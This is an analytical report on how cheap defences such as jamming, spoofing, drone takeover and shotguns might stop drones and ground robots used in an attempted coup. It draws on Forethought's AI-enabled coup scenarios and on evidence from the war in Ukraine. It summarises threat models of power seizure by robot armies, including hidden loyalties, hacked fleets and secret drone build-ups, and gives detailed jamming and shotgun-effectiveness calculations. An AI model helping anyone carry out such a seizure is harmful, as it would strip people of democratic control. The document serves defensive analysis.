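# Cheap Defences Against Drones and Ground Robots in an Attempted Seizure of Power

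## Why would cheap defences matter if someone tried to seize power with robots?

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of a state's central power by a small group, usually with force or the threat of it, and usually within a day or two. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-assisted power grabs at the Oxford research group Forethought, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2025 that there were about 400 attempted military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, of which more than 200 succeeded. In a *robot-heavy seizure of power*, machines would do much of the work that soldiers did in those coups. There is no known case yet. The idea is frightening because the plotters would need to win over few or no troops. But machines have weaknesses that soldiers lack. A guard can jam a radio link, hang a net over a window or park a lorry across a gateway, and doing so may cost less than the machine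 did.

### How a few hundred soldiers take a country

Coups usually work by surprise and bluff. A small force detains the government's leaders, occupies a few well-known buildings and broadcasts that their rule is over, while the rest of the army waits to see who is winning. For his book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000, and seven in Ghana in close detail. In his account, which Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarises, a coup is a coordination game in which each officer wants to do what the others will do, so the side that everyone expects to win does win, even with fewer guns or supporters. Choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, and officers on the spot can rarely tell which side that is.

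The force that carries out a coup can be tiny. In February 1966, about 500 soldiers from Ghana's army of 10,000 overthrew Kwame Nkrumah. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar list even smaller forces: 150 soldiers against President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 against President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 in Ghana in 1981. But Ruth First, writing in 1970 about African coups, named Gabon as a country where outside intervention restored a toppled government.

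The political scientist Erica De Bruin observes, in a passage that opens The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, that plotters who have coordinated well in advance may move no troops and simply announce that they have taken power. Physical defences such as nets and shotguns therefore matter only when plotters have to show or use force.

### The argument that machines could replace the soldiers

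Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar attribute this to soldiers, who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same, so a would-be plotter can hardly suggest a coup to them. A robot has no such loyalty unless somebody builds it in. They argue that once fully autonomous machines could replace human soldiers completely, one person might carry out a coup without human support. The army would not have to automate fully, since a few battalions have been enough for coups in the past.

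They describe four ways to obtain such a force. The state's military robots might be designed to obey a single leader, their developer might have given them a hidden loyalty, or an attacker might hack them. Somebody might also build a private force quickly and in secret, which is the only option for a plotter whose country has no robot army to subvert.

They illustrate that secret build-up with a company whose AI systems have automated research and then physical labour. It has raised trillions of dollars and filled factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which "neutralise" key military and government officials. He then declares himself acting head of state while thousands of small drones patrol the capital and put down any opposition. In another scenario, the head of a national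 AI project orders combat robots to surround the White House, and the generals "watch helplessly". In a third, a president hacks his own army's machines, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.

These are illustrations of a few sentences each, and they assume AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025. They also leave out physical resistance, such as shooting at a drone, jamming it or shutting a door on a robot. Most of the remedies Forethought recommends would be put in place before anyone tried to seize power. They include rules for what AI models may do, audits for hidden loyalties, several independent suppliers of military AI, and a limit on how many autonomous weapons one person commands. Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. This could work during the attempt itself, but a plotter who had built his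 own drones would be unlikely to give the government a way to switch them off. Physical defences would be needed if all these measures failed.

### Where the figure of 10,000 drones comes from

According to the notes to Davidson's 80,000 Hours episode, history suggests that "maybe only 10,000 obedient military drones could seize power". Davidson is more tentative in the conversation itself. When the host, Rob Wiblin, asks for the minimum set of robots and whether to picture millions, Davidson replies that plotters do not have to defeat the army, only to seize symbolic targets, arrest politicians and keep other forces from acting. A few battalions have sometimes managed that. He says the number could be surprisingly low, "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones", if the AI were also very good at political strategy, including building alliances and making the plotters look stronger than they are.

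Davidson bases the number of battalions on history, but the 10,000 figure is a guess. No step in the derivation converts a number of soldiers into a number of drones. Davidson also doesn't specify the type of drone, how many would be in the air at once, or how many the defenders would destroy.

The guess is not absurd, but it leaves a lot unspecified. A battalion has between several hundred and a thousand soldiers, so three battalions come to perhaps 2,000 people, and 10,000 drones would be five for each person. If the drones fly for half an hour on a battery and then need an hour and a half to recharge, only a quarter of the fleet, 2,500, can be aloft at any moment. The fleet also needs places to land and people or machines to recharge it. If the drones instead explode on impact, each can be used only once, and the fleet cannot hold territory. The two jobs in Forethought's scenario, attacking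 officials and patrolling a city, would call for different fleets, because the attack might be over in minutes while the patrols have to go on for days.

### The machines, and what they cannot do without

A drone, in the narrow sense, is a small uncrewed aircraft. The most familiar kind is the camera drone, which runs on a battery, has four or more rotors, and is sold off the shelf to surveyors, police forces and hobbyists. In Ukraine both armies have used camera drones to find targets and drop grenades. The pilot of an FPV ("first-person view") drone steers it using live video from its camera. It usually carries an explosive, and the pilot usually flies it straight into the target. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable that connects it to its pilot, so it has no radio link to jam.

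Ground robots are uncrewed machines on wheels, tracks or legs. Those on wheels or tracks carry the heaviest loads, sometimes including a gun, but struggle with stairs and closed doors. Four-legged robots manage stairs better but carry less. Humanoids, with two legs and two arms, could in principle use a building as people do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid cost about $18 an hour to own and run in early 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1.

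The type of robot matters because a coup involves many different tasks. A small drone can find, follow, frighten or kill a minister, but it cannot arrest him, hold the door of a television studio or occupy a ministry for a week. In an August 2025 interview on episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, Davidson called the one-for-one replacement of soldiers "just a simplification" and predicted hundreds of kinds of equipment under hundreds of control systems.

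For all their variety, these machines share four needs, and a defence works by taking one of them away.

| Need | What the machine relies on | Defences that attack it |
|---|---|---|
| A link or onboard control | A radio signal, a cable, or software that steers without a person | Jamming (drowning the signal in noise); finding the pilot or the control centre |
| Sensing | Cameras, heat sensors, satellite positioning | Spoofing (a false signal, usually of position); smoke and screens; keeping people out of sight |
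| Movement | Rotors, wheels, tracks or legs, and a clear path | Shotguns; interceptor drones, which ram or net other drones; nets and grilles; bollards, ditches and locked doors |
| Power | A battery or fuel, and somewhere to refill | Delay, until the battery runs down; control of charging sites |

Blast-proof walls come closest to being an exception, because they leave the machine intact and make its explosive ineffective. But they still restrict the movement of a robot that needs to get inside.

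Some of the four are easier to attack than others. A drone that can navigate and pursue its target without a live link to a person is much harder to jam, so how useful jamming is depends on how autonomous the machines have become. An autonomous drone still needs its rotors and battery, which can be attacked.

### Guards and civilians

Loyalist guards are the police, soldiers and protection officers who would defend the lawful government. They have weapons, legal authority and fixed posts. They can install grilles and bollards months ahead, and they know roughly where an attacker has to come, but the attacker also knows where they are.

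The harder problem for guards may be deciding whether to act. If Singh is right, most armed people do nothing in the confused first hours of a coup, and plotters rely on that. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that secretly controlling a tenth of an automated army could be enough if the other nine-tenths defaulted to inaction. Human guards can also default to inaction, and a guard who doesn't know whose drones are overhead may well hold his fire.

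Robots could make it easier for guards to resist a coup. Soldiers hang back in coups partly because they do not want to kill their own countrymen, and a guard who brings down a drone kills nobody, provided that it falls on empty ground. Plotters also need wavering officers to believe that the coup has already succeeded, and broken machines outside parliament would be evidence that it has not. No coup has yet tested this reasoning, but if it holds, cheap defences would only have to keep the result in doubt until other people took sides, not destroy the whole force.

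Civilians are numerous, but in most countries few are armed, and they have no posts or training and arrive late. Their power in past coups came largely from the soldiers facing them. Human armies are very reluctant to fire on their own civilians, as Davidson said on 80,000 Hours, and this limits what someone who has just seized power can do. Machines that follow instructions would fire if ordered to, though Davidson suggested on AXRP that a president with a robot army would more probably send protesters home than shoot them all, since looking legitimate would still be useful. Strikes are also less effective if machines can do the strikers' jobs. A crowd could not shame robots as it could conscripts, so it would have to physically obstruct the robots or help the guards who can.

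### Three premises

The claim that cheap defences would be a check on such a coup rests on three premises:

1. The robotic force is small.
2. Defenders can stop much of it cheaply.
3. The plotters can make good the loss only with people.

If all three hold, cheap defences raise the *manpower requirement*, the number of willing people the plotters need to succeed. Each extra recruit might refuse or reveal the plot. This risk has long protected against coups, and machines could remove it.

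The size of the force depends on the kind of coup. A force that a private group builds in secret is the most likely to be small, because every additional factory and warehouse raises the risk of discovery. Yet even in that case Wiblin spoke of "millions, tens of millions of drones", and an economy largely automated by robots might produce them. If the plotters control most of an automated national army, the force is not small, and guards with nets would face the state's own armoured vehicles. A hacker who captures some of the army's machines and disables the rest would have a force somewhere between these two in size.

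Defences that stop much of a robot force make the plotters send more machines. If the plotters need *M* machines to get through and the defenders stop a share *p* of those sent, the plotters must send *M*/(1 − *p*). If 10,000 must arrive, a defence that stops half of the machines raises the number to 20,000. Stopping 90 per cent raises it to 100,000, and stopping 99 per cent raises it to a million. Having to double the force is a nuisance to a rich attacker, but having to multiply it by 100 changes what kind of attack is possible. The formula overstates the defenders' advantage, however, because it holds *p* fixed. A team that stops nine out of ten drones when they come singly may stop far fewer when a hundred come together, a tactic known as saturation.

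Whether a defence is cheap depends on more than the price of a cartridge. The usual measure is the cost exchange, which compares what the defender spends to stop one machine with what that machine cost. A net can do very well by that measure and still be expensive as a policy, because the attackers choose which building to attack and the defenders have to protect and staff every likely target and train people to defend it.

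At first glance, the premise about people is the most doubtful, because plotters who lost 5,000 drones might replace them before they considered recruiting anyone.

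## When do jamming and spoofing stop a drone or robot?

A shotgun stops one drone at a time, while a jammer affects every machine within reach that receives on the frequency it floods, for as long as it has power. That makes jamming well suited to guards facing a force that relies on numbers. But jamming disrupts only the radio link, and in Ukraine, where drone makers have had years to respond to it, many drones no longer have one.

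### What a jammed machine does

A radio-controlled drone normally needs one signal to carry the pilot's commands and another, on a different frequency, to send video back. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains that a jammer broadcasts a stronger signal on the same channel. Many drones also receive a third signal, from navigation satellites. How a drone responds to jamming depends on which of the three signals it loses.

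When jamming stops a drone's receiver from picking the pilot's commands out of the noise, the flight computer soon switches to a response its maker or owner chose in advance. A camera drone will usually hover, land on the spot, or climb and fly back to where it took off. An FPV drone has fewer options. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes a former Slovak officer's six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. The team's drones were built without a compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation to save money, so they could not find their own way home and fell out of the sky when jammed. A jammed drone might still fall on its target. Radio contact often fades near the ground anyway, so pilots climb, point the drone at the target and let it coast. A jammer that takes effect only in the last few metres may therefore spoil the aim without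 preventing the explosion.

Video travels in the other direction, from the drone to the pilot. To block it, a jammer has to interfere with the pilot's receiver, which is perhaps kilometres from the building under attack, so a jammer next to that building is badly placed. If the video does fail, the drone still responds to commands, but the pilot can't see where it is going.

Satellite positioning signals travel about 20,000 km and are very faint when they arrive, so they are easy to jam. A camera drone that loses them stays in the air but drifts with the wind and cannot navigate home. If a guard jams the control link too, the drone may drift instead of flying home. Losing satellite positioning has little effect on an FPV pilot who steers by landmarks.

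### How close the jammer has to be

Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. A drone that is close to the jammer and far from its pilot therefore receives much more noise than commands. In free space, and with equal antennas, the standard textbook calculation gives the ratio of jamming to control signal at the drone, in decibels:

10 log(jammer power / operator power) + 20 log(operator distance / jammer distance)

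Decibels are logarithmic, so a signal 10 dB stronger has ten times the power, and one 20 dB stronger has a hundred times. The formula multiplies the logarithm of distance by 20, but that of power by only 10, because received power falls with the square of distance.

Suppose the operator is 5 km from the drone and transmits with the same power as the jammer, so the first term is zero. A jammer 200 m from the drone is 25 times closer than the operator, so the noise arrives 625 times as strong as the commands, which is 28 dB. At 2 km the jammer is only 2.5 times closer and the ratio falls to 8 dB. A link that tolerates 20 dB of interference, far more than a simple analogue link does, still works when the noise is 100 times as strong as the commands. It fails when the jammer is closer than 500 m, a tenth of the operator's distance, so the jammer would block it from 200 m but not from 2 km.

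Changing one thing at a time shows what each side can do about it.

| Case | Operator to drone | Jammer to drone | Jamming over control signal | Link that tolerates 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal powers, jammer near | 5 km | 200 m | 28 dB | Fails |
| Equal powers, jammer far | 5 km | 2 km | 8 dB | Survives |
| Jammer 100 times as powerful | 5 km | 2 km | 28 dB | Fails |
| Operator moves closer | 1 km | 200 m | 14 dB | Survives |
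| Jammer spreads its power over 100 channels | 5 km | 200 m | 8 dB | Survives |

For a capital, the worrying case is the operator who moves closer. Jajcay's pilots were often up to 10 km from their drones, but a plotter could fly from a hotel room a few streets from the ministry. Each time he halves his distance from the drone, he halves the radius that a given jammer protects. Being so close would also make him easy for the police to reach if they could find him. Tall buildings make the protected radius harder to calculate, because they can block the pilot's signal, which prevented Jajcay's team from hitting some targets, but they can also shield the drone from the jammer.

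Jammers that transmit in all directions typically protect a radius of 200 to 300 m, according to Ukrainska Pravda. That is enough for a building but not for a government district. Directional antennas reach several kilometres because they concentrate their power in a narrow beam, but somebody has to know where to point them. The Ukrainian manufacturer Kvertus says its all-round antenna reaches up to 8 km. Extending the range from 250 m to 8 km would take about a thousand times the power if nothing else changed.

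Some drones do not need a control link at the end of the flight. In Ukraine, a person may pick the target and let the drone fly the last 100 to 1,000 m by itself (DroneXL, 2026). A jammer with a 300 m radius may then have no link to disrupt by the time the drone comes within range.

Drone makers also counter jamming by using more frequencies. In 2023 most drones in Ukraine used a few standard bands. By 2025 they used many more, and jammers had to cover all of them. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study based on 38 interviews, finds that jamming coverage along the front is still too thin for the range of frequencies now in use. Some drones also hop between frequencies in flight. A Ukrainian officer who runs his brigade's jamming told Ukrainska Pravda that his unit examines the chip of a drone that got through, works out which frequencies the Russians could use next, and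 orders equipment in advance. Guards facing a coup would have no wreckage from earlier attacks to examine, so they would probably learn the plotters' frequencies during the attack.

### False positions and stolen controls

A spoofer transmits imitations of the satellite signals. Once the drone's receiver has locked on to the stronger imitations, it calculates a false position. If the drone is hovering over a square and the spoofer gradually shifts its calculated position 50 m to the east, the flight computer compensates by flying it 50 m west. The defender can therefore move the drone without interfering with its control link, and with enough care could move it away from a crowd.

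This does not work against a drone that does not use satellites, such as Jajcay's FPVs. It has mattered most against Russia's Shahed-type attack drones, which fly for hundreds of kilometres and are far larger than the drones a coup would probably involve. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, citing the Institute for the Study of War, reports that electronic warfare of all kinds accounted for 45 per cent of them over one two-month period. The advantage may not have lasted. The commentator Vernon writes in *Fighting for Survival* that Russia later patched the defects that had made these drones vulnerable to spoofing.

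A more ambitious defence is to take over the drone's control protocol. The defender identifies the exact frequency in use at that moment, then sends commands in the format the drone expects from its own controller. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that researchers at the Aerospace Corporation in California did this in several tests and landed the drone safely. This method lets the defender choose where the drone lands. Jamming may also force a drone down, but James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies warned in the same article that nobody can predict how.

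Takeover works best against shop-bought drones whose protocol the defenders have already studied. If a drone accepts only cryptographically signed commands, defenders can't forge them without the key. A plotter who builds machines in secret, as in Forethought's scenario, would presumably require signed commands. Takeover might work better for a lawful government whose own robots had been subverted, because it might still hold the keys.

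A radio link that nobody can disrupt may still reveal a drone's target or its pilot's position. One of Molloy's interviewees recalled that defenders could tune a portable receiver to an FPV's analogue video and see what it was about to hit, although digital links have made this much harder. The manufacturer DJI has sold a receiver that reads the serial number of a DJI drone and the position of its pilot, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such a receiver would be very useful against careless plotters who bought their drones from DJI.

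### How many drones jamming has stopped in Ukraine

Jamming worked well at first. In 2022 and 2023 most Russian FPV drones used radio, and Ukrainian jammers, together with guns and nets, made them less effective, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, which gives no percentage for those years. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* reports a Russian counter-drone unit's claim that 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPVs near Bakhmut did not reach their targets. The unit was describing its own success, and distance and terrain also contributed to those failures.

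Jajcay's figures are much more reliable, because he recorded his own team's flights in 2024 and 2025. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of sorties. Ukrainian jamming that the team hadn't been warned about accounted for about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones for at least another 3 per cent. The drone hit its intended target and exploded properly in only 43 per cent of sorties.

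The 31 per cent comes from one team in one sector with heavy fighting. Commanders sometimes insisted on flying into areas where jammers were almost certainly on, which raised the figure. Leaving out the missions that the team refused lowered it. Counting those missions reduces the success rate to between 20 and 30 per cent, which implies that between 30 and 53 per cent of the requested flights never took off, because of weather, faults or interference. Jajcay says that FPV operations became "effectively impossible" where jammers were available and switched on. The 31 per cent is therefore an average over places with and without a working jammer, and a well-equipped guard post facing the same drones should do considerably better.

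The evidence for 2026 is less specific. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) puts the typical effectiveness of FPVs at 20 to 50 per cent, with large differences between units and sectors. This estimate is based on fragmentary Ukrainian reports and does not separate failures due to jamming from those due to missed targets or gunfire. The clearest change by 2026 was that jammers could affect a smaller share of drones. According to an analyst cited by Euromaidan Press, 60 per cent of Russian FPVs in certain key sectors were fibre-optic models.

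If jamming stops 31 per cent of drones, plotters who need 10,000 to get through must send about 14,500. If 60 per cent of their fleet is controlled by cable and jamming stops 31 per cent of the rest, they lose about 12 per cent in total and need to send only about 11,400. In either case, the extra drones are a modest expense for anyone who could afford the first 10,000.

### Drones on a cable

Molloy reports that the electronic-warfare specialist Serhii Beskrestnov first documented a Russian FPV flying on a fibre-optic cable on 7 March 2024, and that the Ukrainians copied it within a week. A Ukrainian manufacturer told her that his company had built one in 2022, but half a kilometre of cable then cost $1,000. Commands and video pass along a glass thread thinner than fishing line, so jammers cannot cut the link and radio detectors cannot pick up the drone.

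Russia first used fibre-optic drones on a large scale in its Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops had entered in August 2024. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, writes that Kursk suited the drones because the Ukrainians there depended on a single supply road, from Sumy to Sudzha, so Russian pilots knew where the lorries would be. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, a ratio that Sutea calls unprecedented, and withdrew in March 2025. Part of his evidence is strike videos that Russian bloggers chose to publish, which are likely to exaggerate the drones' success, and he writes only that the drones helped to make the position unsustainable. Even so, jammers that had protected the lorries from radio-controlled drones could not stop fibre-optic ones.

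The drones then spread along the rest of the front, and Ukraine had approved more than 80 designs of its own within months. Their range also grew. Molloy gives a typical 15 to 25 km in January 2026 and reports of 40 to 50 km later, though plotters in a city would need far less. The ability to fly indoors would matter more to them than range. One of Molloy's interviewees says a fibre-optic drone can fly down a corridor, descend a stairwell and search a basement, where a radio-controlled FPV would lose its signal. It can also land, wait for hours and take off again when somebody appears. A jammer at the front gate of a ministry would not stop such a drone from following ministers inside.

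The cable adds weight and can snag, and pilots cannot easily double back or circle a target without tangling it. Several operators whom Jajcay met resisted using fibre-optic drones for these reasons. In the woods of Kursk, the drones had to fly slowly to protect the cable, which gave Ukrainian soldiers time to see them and shoot at them. In a capital, the cable would have to survive street corners, traffic and closing doors, so experience in fields and woods is a poor guide to how long it would last.

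Cable has also become expensive. In 2025, according to Jajcay, a drone with 10 km of it cost about twice as much as a radio model. In May 2026 Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) reported that the price of a 50 km spool had risen from about $300 to $2,500, when a radio FPV could cost as little as $350. In November the Financial Times reported a rise from about $4 to $30 per kilometre since the spring, according to a summary for Russian state media by Николаев, *Стало известно, что осложнит выпуск дронов на Украине* (2026). These figures are hard to reconcile, since $2,500 for 50 km is already $50 per kilometre, but they may describe different grades of fibre, or one may be for a finished spool and the other for bare fibre. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* attributes the increase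 to the construction of AI data centres, which use the same material, and reports that one Ukrainian firm was paying ten times as much as before.

These prices are a burden for an army that uses thousands of drones a day, but they would be a minor expense for a coup. At $30 per kilometre, 5 km of cable costs $150, so equipping 10,000 drones would cost $1.5 million. They would need 50,000 km of cable, about 0.03 per cent of the 146 million km that the Financial Times estimates drone makers could want by the end of 2026. Neither the cost nor the size of the order would probably expose the plot.

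### Ground robots and satellite links

A ground robot that loses its link stops, or continues along a planned route if its software allows. Bidochko (2026) writes in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that a broken video link in Ukraine can leave a robot stranded in a crater or on an open road. But an interruption does not always end the mission. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot on a 12-hour trip to fetch a wounded soldier survived a drone strike, briefly lost communications and still brought him back alive.

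Makers designed many early ground robots for a control range of 2 to 5 km. Supply routes have since grown to 15 to 20 km or more, so units switch between radio, cable, relay drones and Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Bidochko reports that since mid-2026 Russia has fielded dedicated systems that jam Starlink by flooding the frequencies its terminals use. Russia aims them at Ukrainian drones flying far behind the front, but they also affect any ground robot on the same connection. As late as May 2026, the military analyst Rob Lee had described Starlink to the Kyiv Independent as almost impossible to jam. Even without jamming, Starlink often cannot carry the continuous video that an armed robot has to send back.

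SpaceX can shut off the Starlink terminals that some drones rely on, which is more thorough than any jamming. In February 2026 it disabled thousands of smuggled and stolen terminals that Russian forces had been using, some of them to steer attack drones, according to Euromaidan Press. It could presumably cut off plotters too, if it could tell their terminals from everyone else's and was willing to act within hours. The Russians responded with mesh radio, in which every drone relays signals for the others. Jamming a few of the drones is not enough, because messages go around them.

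Jamming satellite links may do little to help guards in a capital, because the distances are short and a robot that has to cross a square can use ordinary radio or a cable.

### Caracas, 4 August 2018

Jammers may have helped to save President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela from a drone attack. He was addressing a military parade in Caracas when a large camera drone carrying about a kilogram of explosive blew up roughly 100 yards away. Fourteen seconds later, a second drone hit an apartment building two blocks away, according to AINonline's *Venezuelan Attack Stokes Fresh Drone Fears* (2018). Maduro was unhurt, but seven members of the National Guard were injured.

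Venezuelan officials credited jamming equipment with partly foiling the drone attack on the president. The interior minister said that one drone flew over the president's stand but lost contact with its operator because of a signal inhibitor, according to Defense Update's *Counter-Drone Tech May Have Repelled the Assassination Attack in Venezuela*. A man who claimed to be an organiser of the attack instead told CNN (2019) that the president's mobile-phone blockers had suddenly come back on and set off the charges too early. *Venezuela President in Apparent Failed Drone Assassination Attempt* (Murison, 2018) reported that the group that claimed responsibility on social media at the time blamed snipers.

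The opposition leader Juan Guaidó suspected that the government had staged the attack, and John Bolton, then US national security adviser, raised the same possibility the next morning. US officials briefed on the intelligence later told CNN that they believed it was a real attack that had gone wrong. According to DroneDJ's *Analysis supports claim drones were used in assassination attempt of President Maduro*, the investigative group Bellingcat concluded from public footage that there were two drones, that both probably carried explosives, and that nobody could tell from it who had sent them.

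The minister and the organiser were on opposite sides, so their agreement that the blockers played a part is some evidence that they did. But each had a reason to say so, because the minister could take credit for good protection and the organiser could blame the blockers instead of bad flying. They also disagree about what the blockers did, and neither offers a measurement of the signal. If the organiser is right, the blockers had been off and came on just in time, which is closer to luck than to a working defence. On either account, jamming may have moved the explosion away from the president without preventing it, and the guardsmen below were injured. In any case, two radio-controlled drones bought online are an easy target for jamming by the standards of 2026.

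### Who controls the spectrum in a coup

A jammer also disrupts the signals of the people using it. When the Ukrainians planned to jam, Jajcay's team could not take off, sometimes for hours. Infantrymen with small jammers often switched them on as soon as they heard a drone, without checking whose it was. A consultant to a Ukrainian military charity told Ukrainska Pravda that units misuse most of their jamming equipment or harm their own side with it. Some had put the antennas inside metal boxes or under nets that blocked the signal. Guards who use nets and jammers at the same building could have the same problem. A manufacturer says learning to use the equipment takes about six days, so training could fix these mistakes, but guards would need it before a coup began.

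The loyalist guards and everyone whose support they need depend on radios and phones. Singh's account of coups, in which officers wait to see which side the others expect to win, implies that a government must be able to tell the country that it is still in office. If defenders jam all signals in the centre of the capital to stop drones, they also stop the government from communicating, and officers elsewhere may well take its silence as a sign that it has fallen.

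This problem is worst with mobile networks. Molloy describes how some drones in Ukraine carry ordinary SIM cards, and their pilots steer them over the same commercial networks that civilians use. To stop such a drone by radio, the defenders would have to jam or shut down the mobile network for everybody nearby. Russia has restricted mobile internet to counter Ukrainian long-range drones, but the Kyiv Independent found that the restrictions inconvenienced ordinary Russians and had no apparent effect on whether the drones could reach their targets.

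Plotters can jam too, and it may disrupt them less than it disrupts the guards. Russia now fits jammers to some of its Shahed-type drones to disrupt Ukraine's interceptor drones, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister confirmed in an interview reported by UNITED24 Media. When both sides control their drones by radio, jamming grounds both, as Jajcay saw. But if the plotters' machines use cables or steer themselves, the plotters can jam every frequency in the city and keep flying while the guards lose touch with one another. They can also attack the guards' jammers. A jammer reveals its position whenever it is on, and one of Molloy's interviewees said that his side often sent a single drone to destroy the jamming station before the rest followed.

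Guards can reduce the harm that jamming does to them by using wired telephones between posts and by jamming selectively, which means blocking only the frequency that a hostile drone is using. Ukraine's defence-technology agency Brave1 regards selective jamming as the most promising direction, but it requires sensors that identify the frequency first. Guards also need to have settled in advance who may give the order to jam, which is a question of law as well as of command. If a guard has to call a ministry for permission, the plotters may already have cut the line.

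## How well do shotguns and interceptor drones work against small drones?

A shotgun can bring down both fibre-optic and radio-controlled drones, and the guard firing it does not need to know the drone's control frequency. Both armies in Ukraine use shotguns as a last resort. Interceptor drones reach much farther, but they need pilots, and the defenders must detect the target early enough to launch an interceptor.

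### Why pellets beat a bullet

At a shotgun demonstration for American officers in May 2026, the analyst Paul Schwennesen said that hitting a moving drone with one bullet was "next to impossible" (Siebert, 2026, *Fort Leavenworth SAMS students get hands-on counter-drone shotgun demo*). A bullet has to hit the drone itself, which may be only 30 cm across and is mostly gaps between thin arms. A shotgun cartridge of the kind Ukrainians use holds perhaps 140 pellets. At 50 m the pellets have spread to a width of 1 to 2 m, according to *Shotgun Defense* (SOF News, 2025), so a shooter whose aim is half a metre off still has a chance of hitting the drone.

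The same spread makes the weapon much less effective at long range. Suppose that at 50 m, 144 pellets are spread evenly over a circle 2 m wide, with an area of 3.1 m², and the solid parts of the drone present 0.03 m² to the shooter. On average 1.4 pellets will hit, and the chance of at least one hit is 1 − e^(−1.4), or about 75 per cent. At 100 m the circle is twice as wide and has four times the area, so the average falls to 0.34 pellets and the chance of a hit to 29 per cent, even with perfect aim.

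One hit may not be enough either, because pellets are light and slow down quickly. According to a Ukrainian shotgun trainer who writes the blog Rem870, a 3 mm lead pellet carries 4.7 joules at 50 m but only 1.3 at 100 m. A tungsten pellet of the same size is heavier and harder, and carries 12 joules at 50 m and 5.4 at 100 m.

FPV drones are also tougher than they look, because they were developed from racing drones, which crash often. In Calibre Defence's *Countering FPVs*, the ballistics specialist Paul Bradley explains that a pellet may shatter the brittle propeller of a shop-bought camera drone but only punch a hole in an FPV's flexible one, and the pilot can adjust the motor and fly on. Because the drone moves when hit, much of the pellets' energy also goes into pushing it instead of breaking it.

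Estimates of a shotgun's useful range against FPVs cluster around 50 m. The trainer at Rem870 found lead shot reliable to about 40 m and tungsten shot to about 60 m. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Shotguns Are Fast Becoming Ukrainian Soldiers' Last Line of Defense*, James Fensom, a former British soldier serving with Ukrainian military intelligence, gives 50 to 60 m for a good shot. Some writers quote 100 m, which is better read as an outer limit.

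### How long the shooter has

A shooter has between one and ten seconds to fire at an FPV, according to *Special Report*, Reardon's article on anti-drone ammunition for the defence publisher Janes. At 112 km/h, a speed Calibre Defence gives for the FPVs used in Ukraine, a drone covers 31 m every second and flies the last 50 m in 1.6 seconds, near the bottom of that range.

The shooter cannot use all of that time, because a drone that has lost its motors keeps moving for another 15 to 20 m, according to Rem870. To be reasonably sure that the wreck falls short, the shooter has to hit the drone while it is still more than 20 m away.

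| Drone's speed | Time from 50 m to the shooter | Time from 50 m to 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 5.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 64 km/h | 2.8 s | 1.7 s |
| 112 km/h | 1.6 s | 1.0 s |
| 144 km/h | 1.3 s | 0.8 s |

A drone that crosses in front of the shooter is harder to hit than one flying straight at him. The pellets take about 0.15 seconds to travel 50 m, while a drone crossing at 112 km/h moves nearly 5 m, more than twice the width of the shot pattern, so the shooter has to aim ahead of it. Hunters do this by habit, but most soldiers and police officers have only practised on stationary targets.

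Shooters often have more time in real attacks than in the lower rows of the table. Pilots slow down to search, turn and line up, and the trainer at Rem870 says shooters hit most often at these moments. Fibre-optic drones are generally larger and slower than radio models, which makes them somewhat easier to shoot. In a capital, an FPV pilot would have to slow down for corners, but a guard might not see the drone until it came round the last one, perhaps 30 m away.

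### What the tests found

The least encouraging test comes from Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade, which simulated FPV attacks in late 2024 to compare ordinary cartridges with special anti-drone ones. Isegoria's *In the majority of cases, not only was the FPV not downed* (2024), a blog post, quotes a news report on the results. Most attempts failed to bring the drone down, and some damaged drones flew on because the shot was too weak. The brigade was not selling cartridges, which makes the test more credible. But the quoted report does not give the number of attempts, the distances or the skill of the shooters. The soldiers also used several types of gun, so the results do not provide a failure rate for shotguns.

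A manufacturer's test in the same season went far better. The Swedish ammunition maker Norma built ten FPVs to the standard of those in Ukraine, flew them in different attack patterns and had the Olympic clay-target shooter Aaron Heading fire at them with its new tungsten cartridge. He brought down nine, at 30 to 60 m, usually within three shots. Calibre Defence got these figures from Bradley, whose company sells Norma's ammunition. With only ten drones, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. The larger problem is that Heading is one of the best shots in the world and knew that a drone was coming.

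The two results may not conflict. A champion shooter using tungsten pellets can probably stop most lone FPV drones, while an ordinary soldier using whatever cartridges his unit has probably can't. Loyalist guards would fall somewhere in between, depending mainly on how much they had practised.

Training and tests at shooting ranges in Ukraine support this. The Rem870 trainer has taught dozens of service members, from cadets to special forces, and found that hunters and clay-target shooters did best. With tungsten shot, the tests produced repeatable kills at 36, 54 and 63 m. The longest kill with lead shot was at 70 m, when a single pellet cut a motor wire, which the trainer calls luck. Often the drone came down only at 20 to 30 m. The blog gives distances for successful shots but doesn't count misses, so it doesn't provide a success rate either.

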